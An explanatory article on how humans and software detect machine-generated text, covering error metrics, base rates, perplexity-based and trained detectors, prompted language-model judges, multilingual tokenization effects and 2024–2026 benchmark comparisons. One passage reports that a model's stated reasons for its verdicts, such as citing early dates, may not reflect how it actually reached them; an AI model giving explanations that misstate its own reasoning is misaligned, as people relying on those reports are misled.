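# How Reliably Humans and Detectors Identify Machine-Generated Text Across Languages

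## What is being detected and how errors are counted

Machine-generated text detection is the task of judging, from a finished piece of writing, whether a person or an AI model produced its wording. By 2019, researchers were building tools to detect text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, detection spread beyond research. Teachers now run essays through detectors such as Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram, and editors and online platforms also use detectors to check submissions. Other people rely on their own judgment, or paste the text into a chatbot and ask. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) recount in *Frontier models need only one text* that the literary magazine Granta asked a chatbot in May 2026, after a writer was accused of using AI for a story the magazine had published. The accusation was not upheld, and the story won the Commonwealth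 Short Story Prize.

An undetected machine text often does little harm, but a person who is falsely accused is in a worse position because "proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing it", as Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of Russian text. Published results for detectors range from near-perfect to worse than chance. Much of that variation comes from the language, the length of the texts and the date of the test, and some comes from what the testers called machine-generated and which mistakes they counted.

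### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that estimates which token is likely to come next in a text. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% to "mat", 10% to "floor" and almost nothing to "parliament". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Later training taught such models to follow instructions, but they still produce text one token at a time, as Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) explain in their survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text*. The software usually picks a likely token, so the output tends to be more predictable than human prose, and many detectors rely on this.

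Machine-generated text carries no label of its origin unless the developer deliberately adds one. A detector has to infer how a text was produced from its words alone.

### Five kinds of authorship

The ideas in a text and its wording can come from different places. An essay about a town's flood wall shows the main combinations.

| Kind of text | Ideas | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Person | Person | A student reads about the wall and writes 800 words on it. |
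| AI-polished text | Person | Person, then model | A student drafts the essay and asks a model to smooth the English. |
| Machine-translated human text | Person | Person in one language, software in the other | A student writes the essay in Kazakh and submits a program's English translation. |
| Human wording of a model's ideas | Model | Person | A student asks a model for an outline, closes the chatbot and writes every sentence. |
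| Fully machine-generated text | Model | Model | A student types "write an essay about flood walls" and submits the result. |

Fraser and colleagues class polishing and translation as "controlled" generation, in which a person supplies the complete content and software changes its form. Some definitions of machine-generated text include both. One definition, quoted in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025), covers anything "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would arguably include a letter with one accepted autocorrection. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), an early comparison, detectors averaged 96% accuracy on human documents, but accuracy fell by 20% on documents that people had written in other languages and software had translated into English.

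Text in which people put a model's ideas into their own words is the hardest kind to study, because few clean examples exist. For *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories in person, working only from outlines of stories that a model had generated. The detector Pangram 4 flagged 8% of the results as AI. The team's own detector, also called IdeaLens, judges a document's ideas from an outline of it and flagged 68%. People did write those sentences, so the gap does not mean that Pangram failed. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) had already proposed that detection treat content and language as separate questions.

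### What a yes-or-no verdict does to the middle cases

A detector with two labels has to assign each of the three middle rows of the table to one label or the other. Schnell (2026) formalizes this in *Who Wrote This*. Let Z be the full history of how a document was produced, and X the finished text. Whoever builds a test set applies a rule g that turns the history into a label, Y = g(Z), and the detector then estimates Y from X. A detector that does this very well can still be of no use to a teacher whose rule differs from g.

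Studies and detectors differ on how much AI editing makes a human text count as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count a text once a language model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in their data changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on those documents. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of a set of student essays to which a model had made minor corrections. Those flags would be false accusations at a school that permits help with grammar, but correct at one that bans all AI. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, ran twelve detectors on 14,700 samples polished to different degrees and found that the detectors often flagged even minimal polishing and struggled to tell one degree from another.

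Some detectors add a third label, "mixed", and evaluators must decide how to count it. Epoch AI, a research group, counts a text as detected only when the verdict is "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested alternatives on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's per-essay false positive rate rose by an order of magnitude when the researchers counted both "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts as signs of AI.

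Detectors that report a percentage instead of a label may also be inaccurate. Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, and the results suggest that such tools may overstate minor AI use and understate heavier use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026).

### The measures

A detector gives each text a score and flags those that score above a threshold somebody has chosen. Suppose three machine-generated texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human-written texts score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2.

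The true positive rate is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly flags two of the three machine texts and wrongly flags one of the three human texts. With a threshold of 0.85, it flags only one machine text and no human texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses the false negative rate, the share of machine texts missed, instead of the true positive rate. The false negative and true positive rates add up to 100%.

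Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the example, it is four out of six at both thresholds, although only one of them produces a false accusation.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). At the threshold of 0.5, precision and recall are both two-thirds, so F1 is also two-thirds. At 0.85, precision is 1 and recall is one-third, so F1 is 0.5. F1 is therefore better at the threshold of 0.5, even though that threshold produces the false accusation.

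AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The six texts form nine pairs of one machine text and one human text, and the machine text scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score human text as more machine-like than machine text.

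Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no school could use, many researchers also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents a detector, does this, arguing that falsely accusing a human writer is unacceptable in academic or forensic work. The false positive rate can depend heavily on the threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures showing that the detector GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts from RAID, a large benchmark, at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95.

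Average accuracy also depends on how documents are weighted. Desai and colleagues give four kinds of authorship equal weight, but only 50 of their 36,427 documents are ones in which people worded a model's ideas. Those 50 therefore make up a quarter of the average. Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon scores 88.6% at telling whose ideas a text contains when the four kinds count equally, and about 97% when every document counts equally. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, compared 15 detection models on English text and found that their ranking varied widely with the dataset and the metric.

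### Base rates

How much a detector's flag can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is the share of machine-generated texts among everything the detector checks. Test sets often contain roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts, but real collections of essays may not.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-generated, a detector that catches 90% of them flags 90. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 90 of its 99 flags are right. With a false positive rate of 10%, it flags 90 human essays, so half of its flags are wrong. If the base rate is 2% instead of 10%, only 20 essays are machine-generated and the detector catches 18 of them, while the number of human essays it could wrongly flag rises to 980.

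| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% | 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% |

On a balanced test set, the detector with the 10% false positive rate would have 90% accuracy and 90% precision. In the last row, its accuracy is still 90%, even though five in six of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would have 98% accuracy there.

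By Bayes' theorem, the share of flags that are correct is b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR), where b is the base rate (the share of texts that are machine-generated) and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Schnell applies this to a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine-generated texts. About 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are machine-generated, and 95% are correct when half are. He therefore warns about a screen that reads "98% AI-generated". The number could be a probability, a share of sentences or a rescaled model score. Reading it as a probability requires knowing the base rate the detector's makers assumed, and schools rarely know their own base rate.

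A second detector can help if the two make their mistakes independently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that two detectors both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But this is an average over web pages, and a second detector does not help a writer whose style triggers both.

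Testers need many human texts to measure the false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts has a 37% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100. Even with 9,687 English human documents, Desai and colleagues considered the errors too rare to rank the systems. Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of the documents, and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one.

### How the design of a test changes its result

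In some experiments, readers see one text at a time and judge whether a human or a machine wrote it. In others, they see a human and a machine text side by side and judge which is which. Judging a single text, as a teacher with one essay must, is harder. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), which used pairs, cites an earlier experiment that tried both formats and found higher accuracy with pairs. A reader of a pair only has to decide which text seems more machine-like, without setting a threshold, so the score corresponds to AUROC and not to accuracy on single texts. In the standard model of such judgements, where readers' impressions follow bell curves, someone who is right 69% of the time on single texts will be right 76% of the time on pairs with no more skill.

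Paired comparisons also make judges choose when there may be no right answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 judges to pick the text "written by a human" in 1,999 comparisons, without telling them that both writers had worked with a chatbot. In 54% of comparisons, they chose the text by a writer who had been warned about detection software. That is a real preference, but it does not measure accuracy at spotting machine text.

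Even single-text tests can contain clues to the answers. A reader who knows the proportion of human texts can adjust the answers to match it, so *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns* (2026) hid that proportion from its reader. It also kept the two versions of each paper at least 20 places apart.

Text length also affects detection. Schnell points out that more text can never make the best possible detector worse, though it may not help, and Geng and Poibeau note that actual detectors tend to do less well on short texts. Rajendhran and colleagues trained their detector on documents of at least 500 words, and results from such documents do not carry over to a three-line product review. The choice of machine texts can also make a detector look better than it is. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) observe in *TSM-Bench* that most benchmarks use generic requests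 such as "write an article", whereas Wikipedia editors often give models narrow tasks, such as summarising, whose output tends to be more like human writing.

Finally, researchers have to establish that people wrote the supposedly human texts. They usually use writing from before ChatGPT, as the admissions study did. Date alone is not always enough. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 supposedly human documents out of their false positive test because they suspected machine translation, and they also found old web snippets with AI-written summaries attached. Supervised writing, as in the 50 stories from outlines, is more reliable but slow. For recent news articles, Desai and colleagues used Pangram's classification as the reference. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram had classified as human, and it is unknown which of the two was wrong.

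Old human texts and new machine texts may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with authorship. Kirichenko trained a classifier on his Russian corpus using only the source of each document and none of its text. The classifier's median AUROC was 1.0. A detector tested on a corpus like that could get a perfect score by recognising which website each text came from.

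## How detectors decide

All detectors compare a score with a threshold, but they compute the score in different ways. Statistical detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of the text. Trained classifiers learn a scoring rule from texts labelled human or machine. General-purpose language models such as Claude and Gemini can also produce a score when prompted to judge a text.

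According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity, the basic statistical measure, while its competitor Pangram is a trained classifier that does not use it.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text. The detector runs a model, known as the scoring model, over the finished text. At each position the model gives a probability for every token that could come next, and the detector looks up the probability of the token that is really there. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L,

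log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

and perplexity is e raised to that power, when the logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat" and continues "on the mat". The scoring model gives "on" a probability of 0.5, "the" 0.8 and "mat" 0.4. Their logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.92, so the log-perplexity of the continuation is 0.61 and its perplexity is 1.8. If the last word is instead "parliament", with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 29. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would treat the first version as more machine-like.

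Machine-generated text tends to have low perplexity because of how software picks tokens. Fraser and colleagues describe two common methods. Top-k sampling chooses only among the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling chooses among the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total. Both methods exclude unlikely words that people sometimes use.

Perplexity also depends on the subject and on the prompt, which the detector never sees. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together unless the prompt asks for them, and the scoring model, a small open model called Falcon, gave the answer a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text. A detector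 using perplexity alone would have classified it as human. The reverse error also happens, because predictable text such as "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3" has very low perplexity whoever writes it.

### Fast-DetectGPT

One remedy is to compare the words in a text with other words that could have stood in the same places. DetectGPT, a detector from early 2023, produced about a hundred slightly altered copies of a text and checked whether the original was more probable than the copies. This was slow because the scoring model had to process every copy separately. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much faster method, which cut one set of tests from about 22 hours to 4 minutes.

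Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and works in three steps:

- A sampling model reads the text and draws alternative tokens for every position, each time using the original words that come before it. The default is 10,000 draws.
- A scoring model computes the log-probability of the original tokens and of each set of alternatives.
- The detector subtracts the average for the alternatives, μ, from the log-probability of the original text, and divides by the standard deviation of the alternatives, σ.

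The score is therefore (log p(x) − μ) / σ, the number of standard deviations by which the log probability of the text x exceeds the mean for the alternatives. Bao and colleagues also derived exact formulas for μ and σ, so a program can calculate them without random sampling.

If a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every position, a ten-token text that always uses the most likely candidate scores about 2.9. A text that uses the most likely candidate five times, the next three times and the least likely twice scores exactly 0. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, machine-generated passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0. They explain that a model learns the combined habits of a vast number of writers and tends to favour the most common choice, whereas an individual picks words to fit a meaning. The sampling method also affects the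 score. A program that drew tokens in proportion to the probabilities in this example would average 0 too, but excluding unlikely tokens raises the score.

Ideally, the scoring model would be the model that wrote the text. A teacher rarely knows which model that was, and companies do not release the weights of their leading models. Bao and colleagues therefore also used small open models as stand-ins, assuming that models trained on similar text assign similar probabilities to words. *SPADE* (2026), which compares detectors, runs Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. *Glimpse* (2024) makes proprietary models usable by estimating the missing part of their probability distribution. After the word "President", for instance, the known part might be 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald".

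### The Binoculars ratio

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models. One is the performer, which scores the text. The other is the observer, which supplies a second opinion on which tokens were likely at each position. The detector divides the text's log-perplexity under the performer by its cross-perplexity:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

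Cross-perplexity is the performer's expected log-perplexity if the observer had chosen the tokens. At each position, the detector averages the performer's −log p over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each value by the observer's probability for that token. It then averages the results over the whole text.

Suppose again that only three tokens are possible at some position. The observer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the performer gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected value is −(0.5 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2), or 1.05. Dividing the actual token's value by this expected value gives a ratio, and low ratios point to a machine. If the text contains the first token, its value is −log 0.4, or 0.92, and the ratio is 0.87. If it contains the third, the value is 1.61 and the ratio is 1.53.

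The division corrects for unpredictability that comes from the subject or the prompt. When a passage is about a capybara that has taken up astrophysics, the next word is harder for both models to predict, so cross-perplexity rises along with perplexity. The capybara passage had a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3. This score was below the threshold of 0.901 that Hans and colleagues had set using reference texts, so the detector correctly flagged a passage that would have passed as human on perplexity alone.

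The ratio does not correct for text that the models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and two more of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested were also classified as machine-written. Strings of random tokens scored about 1.35, higher than the human average of about 1. A Binoculars score thus measures whether a similar language model could plausibly have produced the text, which distinguishes most human writing from machine text but can misclassify human text that has been widely copied.

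### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled data, texts that its developers have marked as human or machine. Developers rarely build the classifier from scratch, and many start with an encoder, a language model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its content and style. BERT, an early encoder, learned to do this by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa and Microsoft's mDeBERTa are multilingual encoders trained on text in about 100 languages.

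The developers then fine-tune the encoder, which means adapting it to detection. They add a small layer that turns the encoder's output into a score between 0 and 1, and feed in the labelled texts. The training program slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to move scores towards 1 for machine-generated texts and towards 0 for human ones. The developers don't specify which features to use, so the classifier can learn sentence rhythm or characteristic phrases, but also accidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as the differences in source in Kirichenko's Russian corpus.

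Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, tried to prevent this. For each human text in the training set, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The prompt for a review, for example, gave the business, the number of stars and the word count. For an essay, the model suggested a title for the human version, then wrote its own essay under that title. The developers also removed giveaway phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a classifier might otherwise learn to rely on little else.

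With more data of this kind, results levelled off at about 40,000 examples per type of writing, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million examples in all. Emi and Spero attribute this to how easy most texts are to classify. Once a classifier gets nearly every example right, it has almost no errors left to learn from.

The developers therefore searched for human texts that the classifier got wrong, a technique called hard negative mining. After the first round of training, they ran the classifier over about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, and collected up to 10,000 false positives for most types of writing. They generated a mirror for each of these texts, added both versions to the training set and trained the classifier again. They could repeat this cycle for as long as it helped. Without the mirrors, the classifier could learn that any text on those subjects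 or in that style was human.

In Pangram's own test on human documents held out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For email it fell from 6.60% to zero, although the training set contained no email. Pangram later applied the same idea to machine text that its detector had missed. *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Emi, Spero and Masrour, 2025) describes a classifier trained first on many languages, then on the machine-generated texts where it made its largest errors, together with their human counterparts.

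Newer versions of Pangram use a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, rather than an encoder like XLM-RoBERTa. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a classification layer on top that splits long documents into windows and scores each one. The developers weighted the training and adjusted the outputs so that a false positive would be one-fifth as likely as a false negative. The low false positive rate is therefore partly a result of their choice to favor false negatives over false positives.

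Masrour, Spero and colleagues' *Pangram 3.3* (2026) uses fixed bands to turn scores into labels. A score up to 0.25 means human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more AI. The score represents how much AI contributed to the text, not the probability that a machine wrote it. The developers warn that lists, instructions, templates and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives. They say they made the new version partly to better detect recent models, including Claude 4.7 and GPT 5.4. A trained classifier can miss text from models that write differently from those in its training data, so its developers have to keep adding new examples.

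### Asking a language model

A language model can classify a text when a user prompts it to. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of posts about disasters, used a short prompt that told a model to decide from the text alone whether a post was primarily human-written or AI-generated. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "HUMAN" and "AI" as the next word, rather than relying on its written answer. They converted the difference into a score between 0 and 1, so they could set a threshold as they would for any other detector. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which a person typing into a chatbot does not have.

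Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, used a longer prompt that has the model judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model must first list the text's main features. For each one, it gives an exact quotation and states whether the feature points to a human or an AI, how strongly, and why. It then weighs the evidence, names the deciding factors and estimates, from 0 to 1, what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from AI. A share of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The model has no web access and no other texts for comparison.

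Asking the models for these observations improved some of their verdicts. When people had supplied the ideas and a model had written the prose, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol became more than 10 percentage points more accurate at attributing the ideas. Explanations are also easier to check than a bare score of 0.9, because a student can respond to a quoted sentence and a reason for suspecting it. The models tended to cite hedged assertions as signs of AI prose, stated morals as signs of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Earlier research had linked the same features to human and AI writing.

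A plausible explanation may still not be what produced the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the spread of language models. When it used this argument about texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on the prose was 35.4%, compared with 80.3% for that kind of text overall. The dates may not have caused these errors. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The texts in which Opus mentioned dates may have been harder to classify. Different models also cited largely the same evidence for a given text but agreed less about which piece was decisive. A teacher can use such an explanation as a list of passages to examine, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached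 its answer.

### Tokenizers and writing systems

All of these detectors process text as tokens, and the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from strings common in its training data. If that data is mostly English, common English words get their own tokens, while words in other scripts may be split into single characters or bytes. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three.

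| Sentence | How it is split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the mat. | By GPT-2's tokenizer: The / cat / sat / on / the / mat / . | 7 |
| बिल्ली चटाई पर बैठी। | With a token for every word: बिल्ली / चटाई / पर / बैठी / । | 5 |
| बिल्ली चटाई पर बैठी। | Into bytes, with no Devanagari in the vocabulary | 54 |

The Hindi sentence means the same as the English one. Its two rows show the extremes, and real tokenizers fall between them.

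Splitting a word into more tokens changes its perplexity even when the model assigns the word the same probability. Suppose a scoring model gives बिल्ली, "cat", a probability of 0.01. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 100. If it is split into 18 bytes, the same probability is spread over 18 tokens and the perplexity is about 1.3. Most of those bytes are easy to predict, since every Devanagari character begins with the same byte and the next byte has only two possible values. Human-written Hindi could then look so predictable that a threshold set for English would wrongly flag it.

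Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are less susceptible to this effect. Binoculars uses the ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity, and a nearly certain token adds almost nothing to either, so it barely changes the ratio. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's log-probability with the average for the alternatives, and such a token adds almost nothing to either.

Splitting words into many tokens mainly reduces how much text a classifier can process at once. XLM-RoBERTa accepts up to 512 tokens and Pangram 3.1 accepts 1,024. At the rates in the table, 1,024 tokens would hold almost 900 words of English but only about 76 words of Hindi split into bytes. Both models use multilingual tokenizers, which avoid the most extreme splitting by including pieces of many scripts in their vocabulary.

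A change of alphabet can also disrupt a classifier. Kazakh is usually written in Cyrillic, but Kazakhstan has been preparing to switch to a Latin alphabet, in which the same words become different tokens. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, therefore converts Latin text to Cyrillic before scoring it.

### What the model knows of the language

A statistical detector needs a scoring model that can predict the language. If the model predicts Urdu poorly, its scores don't separate likely Urdu words from unlikely ones, so they can't reveal machine text's preference for likely words. Hans and colleagues saw this when they ran Binoculars on Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic. It rarely flagged human text in languages scarce in its models' training data, but often passed machine text as human. They suspected Falcon's weakness in these languages and expected a stronger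 multilingual pair of models to do better. *VietBinoculars* (2025) adapts the method to Vietnamese and keeps its ratio. Bao and colleagues warn that no single scoring model covers every language and subject well.

When a model predicts a language such as Hindi badly, it gives the words lower probabilities, which can raise perplexity, but splitting the words into many pieces can lower it. The net effect depends on the model and the language, so a detector's English results do not show which kind of error it will make in other languages.

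Trained classifiers depend on an underlying model trained on text in the relevant language and on labelled examples that show how human and machine texts differ in it. Multilingual encoders represent similar content in different languages in similar ways, so training a classifier on labelled English examples can help it classify Kazakh text. The classifier can also carry over patterns that are irrelevant in Kazakh, such as treating certain phrases as signs of machine writing. Pangram 3.1 officially supports 22 languages, including Hindi and Arabic but not Kazakh, Urdu or Vietnamese. Emi and colleagues write that it can work on other languages because of what its underlying model has learned, and they invite users to request an evaluation.

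A prompted model has no separate detection training to transfer between languages, but its accuracy still depends on how well it represents ordinary human writing in each one. A stock phrase that would make an English reader suspect a machine might be good style in formal Arabic or schoolroom Hindi. Desai and colleagues measured very low false positive rates, but only for English.

### Why thresholds shift

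A detector may rank texts well in a new language and still wrongly flag many human texts, because human texts score differently in that language but the threshold hasn't changed. Suppose that human English scores follow a bell curve and that the threshold flags 1% of them. If human scores in another language have the same spread but lie one standard deviation closer to the machine side, the same threshold flags about 9%.

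False positive rates also shift between kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used an open version of Pangram with thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark human texts. On web pages from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. These false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates, so language may not be the main cause.

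The remedy is to reset the threshold using human texts of the kind the detector will check. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* does this with 391 human passages in Kazakh, on topics absent from the classifier's training data, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them, about four, score above it. On a separate set of human texts, the false positive rate was then 0.8%, although with so few texts the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. The study also sets separate thresholds for passages cut to 100 and to 50 words, because scores shift with length as well. This method needs no machine-generated text, only a sample of local writing known to be human, and the study concludes that "a claimed false-positive rate means little without one".

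## Detector accuracy in English and the argument that detection must fail

OpenAI's AI Text Classifier caught 26% of machine-generated text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to company figures reported in The AI Downside's *Can AI Detectors Tell If You Used AI?* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing a "low rate of accuracy". At those rates, if 10% of a school's essays were machine-generated, only about a quarter of the essays the classifier flagged would be machine-generated.

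The best detectors of English text now catch about 97% of fully machine-generated documents and almost never flag human-written ones. But in 2023, researchers published a mathematical argument that even the best detectors must eventually fail, because language models will write more and more like people. Three years of newer models and detectors make it possible to check that prediction.

### Tests from 2024 to September 2026

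In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released the RAID benchmark to give anyone a standard way to check detector companies' claims. It contains 10 million documents, including news articles, blog posts and recipes, and has a public leaderboard. Tech Brew (2024) reported that detectors could do well on one kind of writing and badly on another, and that some detectors that reliably caught machine text also misidentified human writing as machine-generated.

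In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that detectors differed widely in accuracy. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and open-source alternatives on 1,992 passages of six everyday kinds, such as news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews. Open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse, and its results largely held on passages of under 50 words. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many errors of one kind it can tolerate, such as 1% of human texts flagged, and then compare detectors on the other kind.

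Epoch AI tested the same three companies' detectors in mid-2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, though their actual false positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 passages of fiction. Epoch AI also tested the detectors on 297 passages written from short, plain prompts by three models from that spring, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No detector missed more than two. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

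On September 30, 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?* The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. Researchers had mostly dismissed asking a chatbot who wrote a text, because earlier models did worse at this than trained detectors. The Vals evaluation used private writing samples that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to Desai and colleagues, it showed that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could compete with commercial detectors.

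### The November 2026 comparison

Desai and colleagues then extended the Vals evaluation. They ran ten language models and three trained detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 existing benchmarks of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. The documents averaged about 750 words. People had written 11,689 of them without AI, and models had written 16,149. In another 8,539, a model had written, reworded or polished text based on a person's ideas. The remaining 50 were the stories in which people put a model's ideas into their own words.

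The table shows the percentage of each kind of document for which each system correctly judged who wrote the prose. ProseLens is an open detector from the University of Maryland, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a Chinese model that anyone can download.

| System | Human text | Human wording of a model's ideas | Fully machine-generated text | Person's ideas in AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7 | 100 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
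| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 83.3 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 96.7 | not scored |
| ProseLens | 99.9 | 100 | 93.9 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8 | 70.0 | 93.4 | 62.5 |

Carbon and Pangram each catch about 97% of fully machine-generated texts. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol catch slightly more, but they also wrongly flag more human texts. Of the 9,687 English human texts, Pangram flagged none, Carbon one, Opus 5.5 and Sol about ten each, and DeepSeek about 208. A more sensitive setting that let Carbon flag up to 1% of the human texts, or about 97, would raise the share of all AI prose it catches, including the polished texts, only from 91.8% to 94.6%.

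These figures also provide a check on Pangram's advertised error rates. In *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher quotes the company's claims that it falsely flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts. Zero false flags in 9,687 texts fits the first claim but can't confirm it, because a true rate of 0.03%, seven times higher, could produce the same result. The second claim did not hold on these benchmarks, where Pangram missed 3.3% of the fully machine-generated texts, about ten times the advertised share.

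The false positive count covers only English because it excludes 2,002 documents for suspected machine translation, including all the non-English ones. With those documents included, Carbon correctly identifies 99.7% of human texts and Pangram 99.9%. Carbon makes roughly 30 to 40 errors, all but one of them on the excluded documents. Its false positive rate on those documents is therefore between 1.4% and 2%, compared with 0.01% on the English set. Translation software may have produced some of those texts, but the totals are also consistent with Carbon being much less reliable outside English.

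### Polished text and borrowed ideas

All the systems did worst on prose that a model had written or reworded for a person. Even the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified about one in six of these documents as human. Some of those classifications are hard to call mistakes, because the lightest edits typically changed only about 15 words in 750. But the benchmark with those edits contributed only 643 of the 8,539 documents. Even if Carbon had misclassified all 643, they would account for less than half of its roughly 1,600 errors on this kind of text.

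Ronacher writes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant will often find that Pangram labels their posts 100% AI, even though the posts don't feel that way to them.

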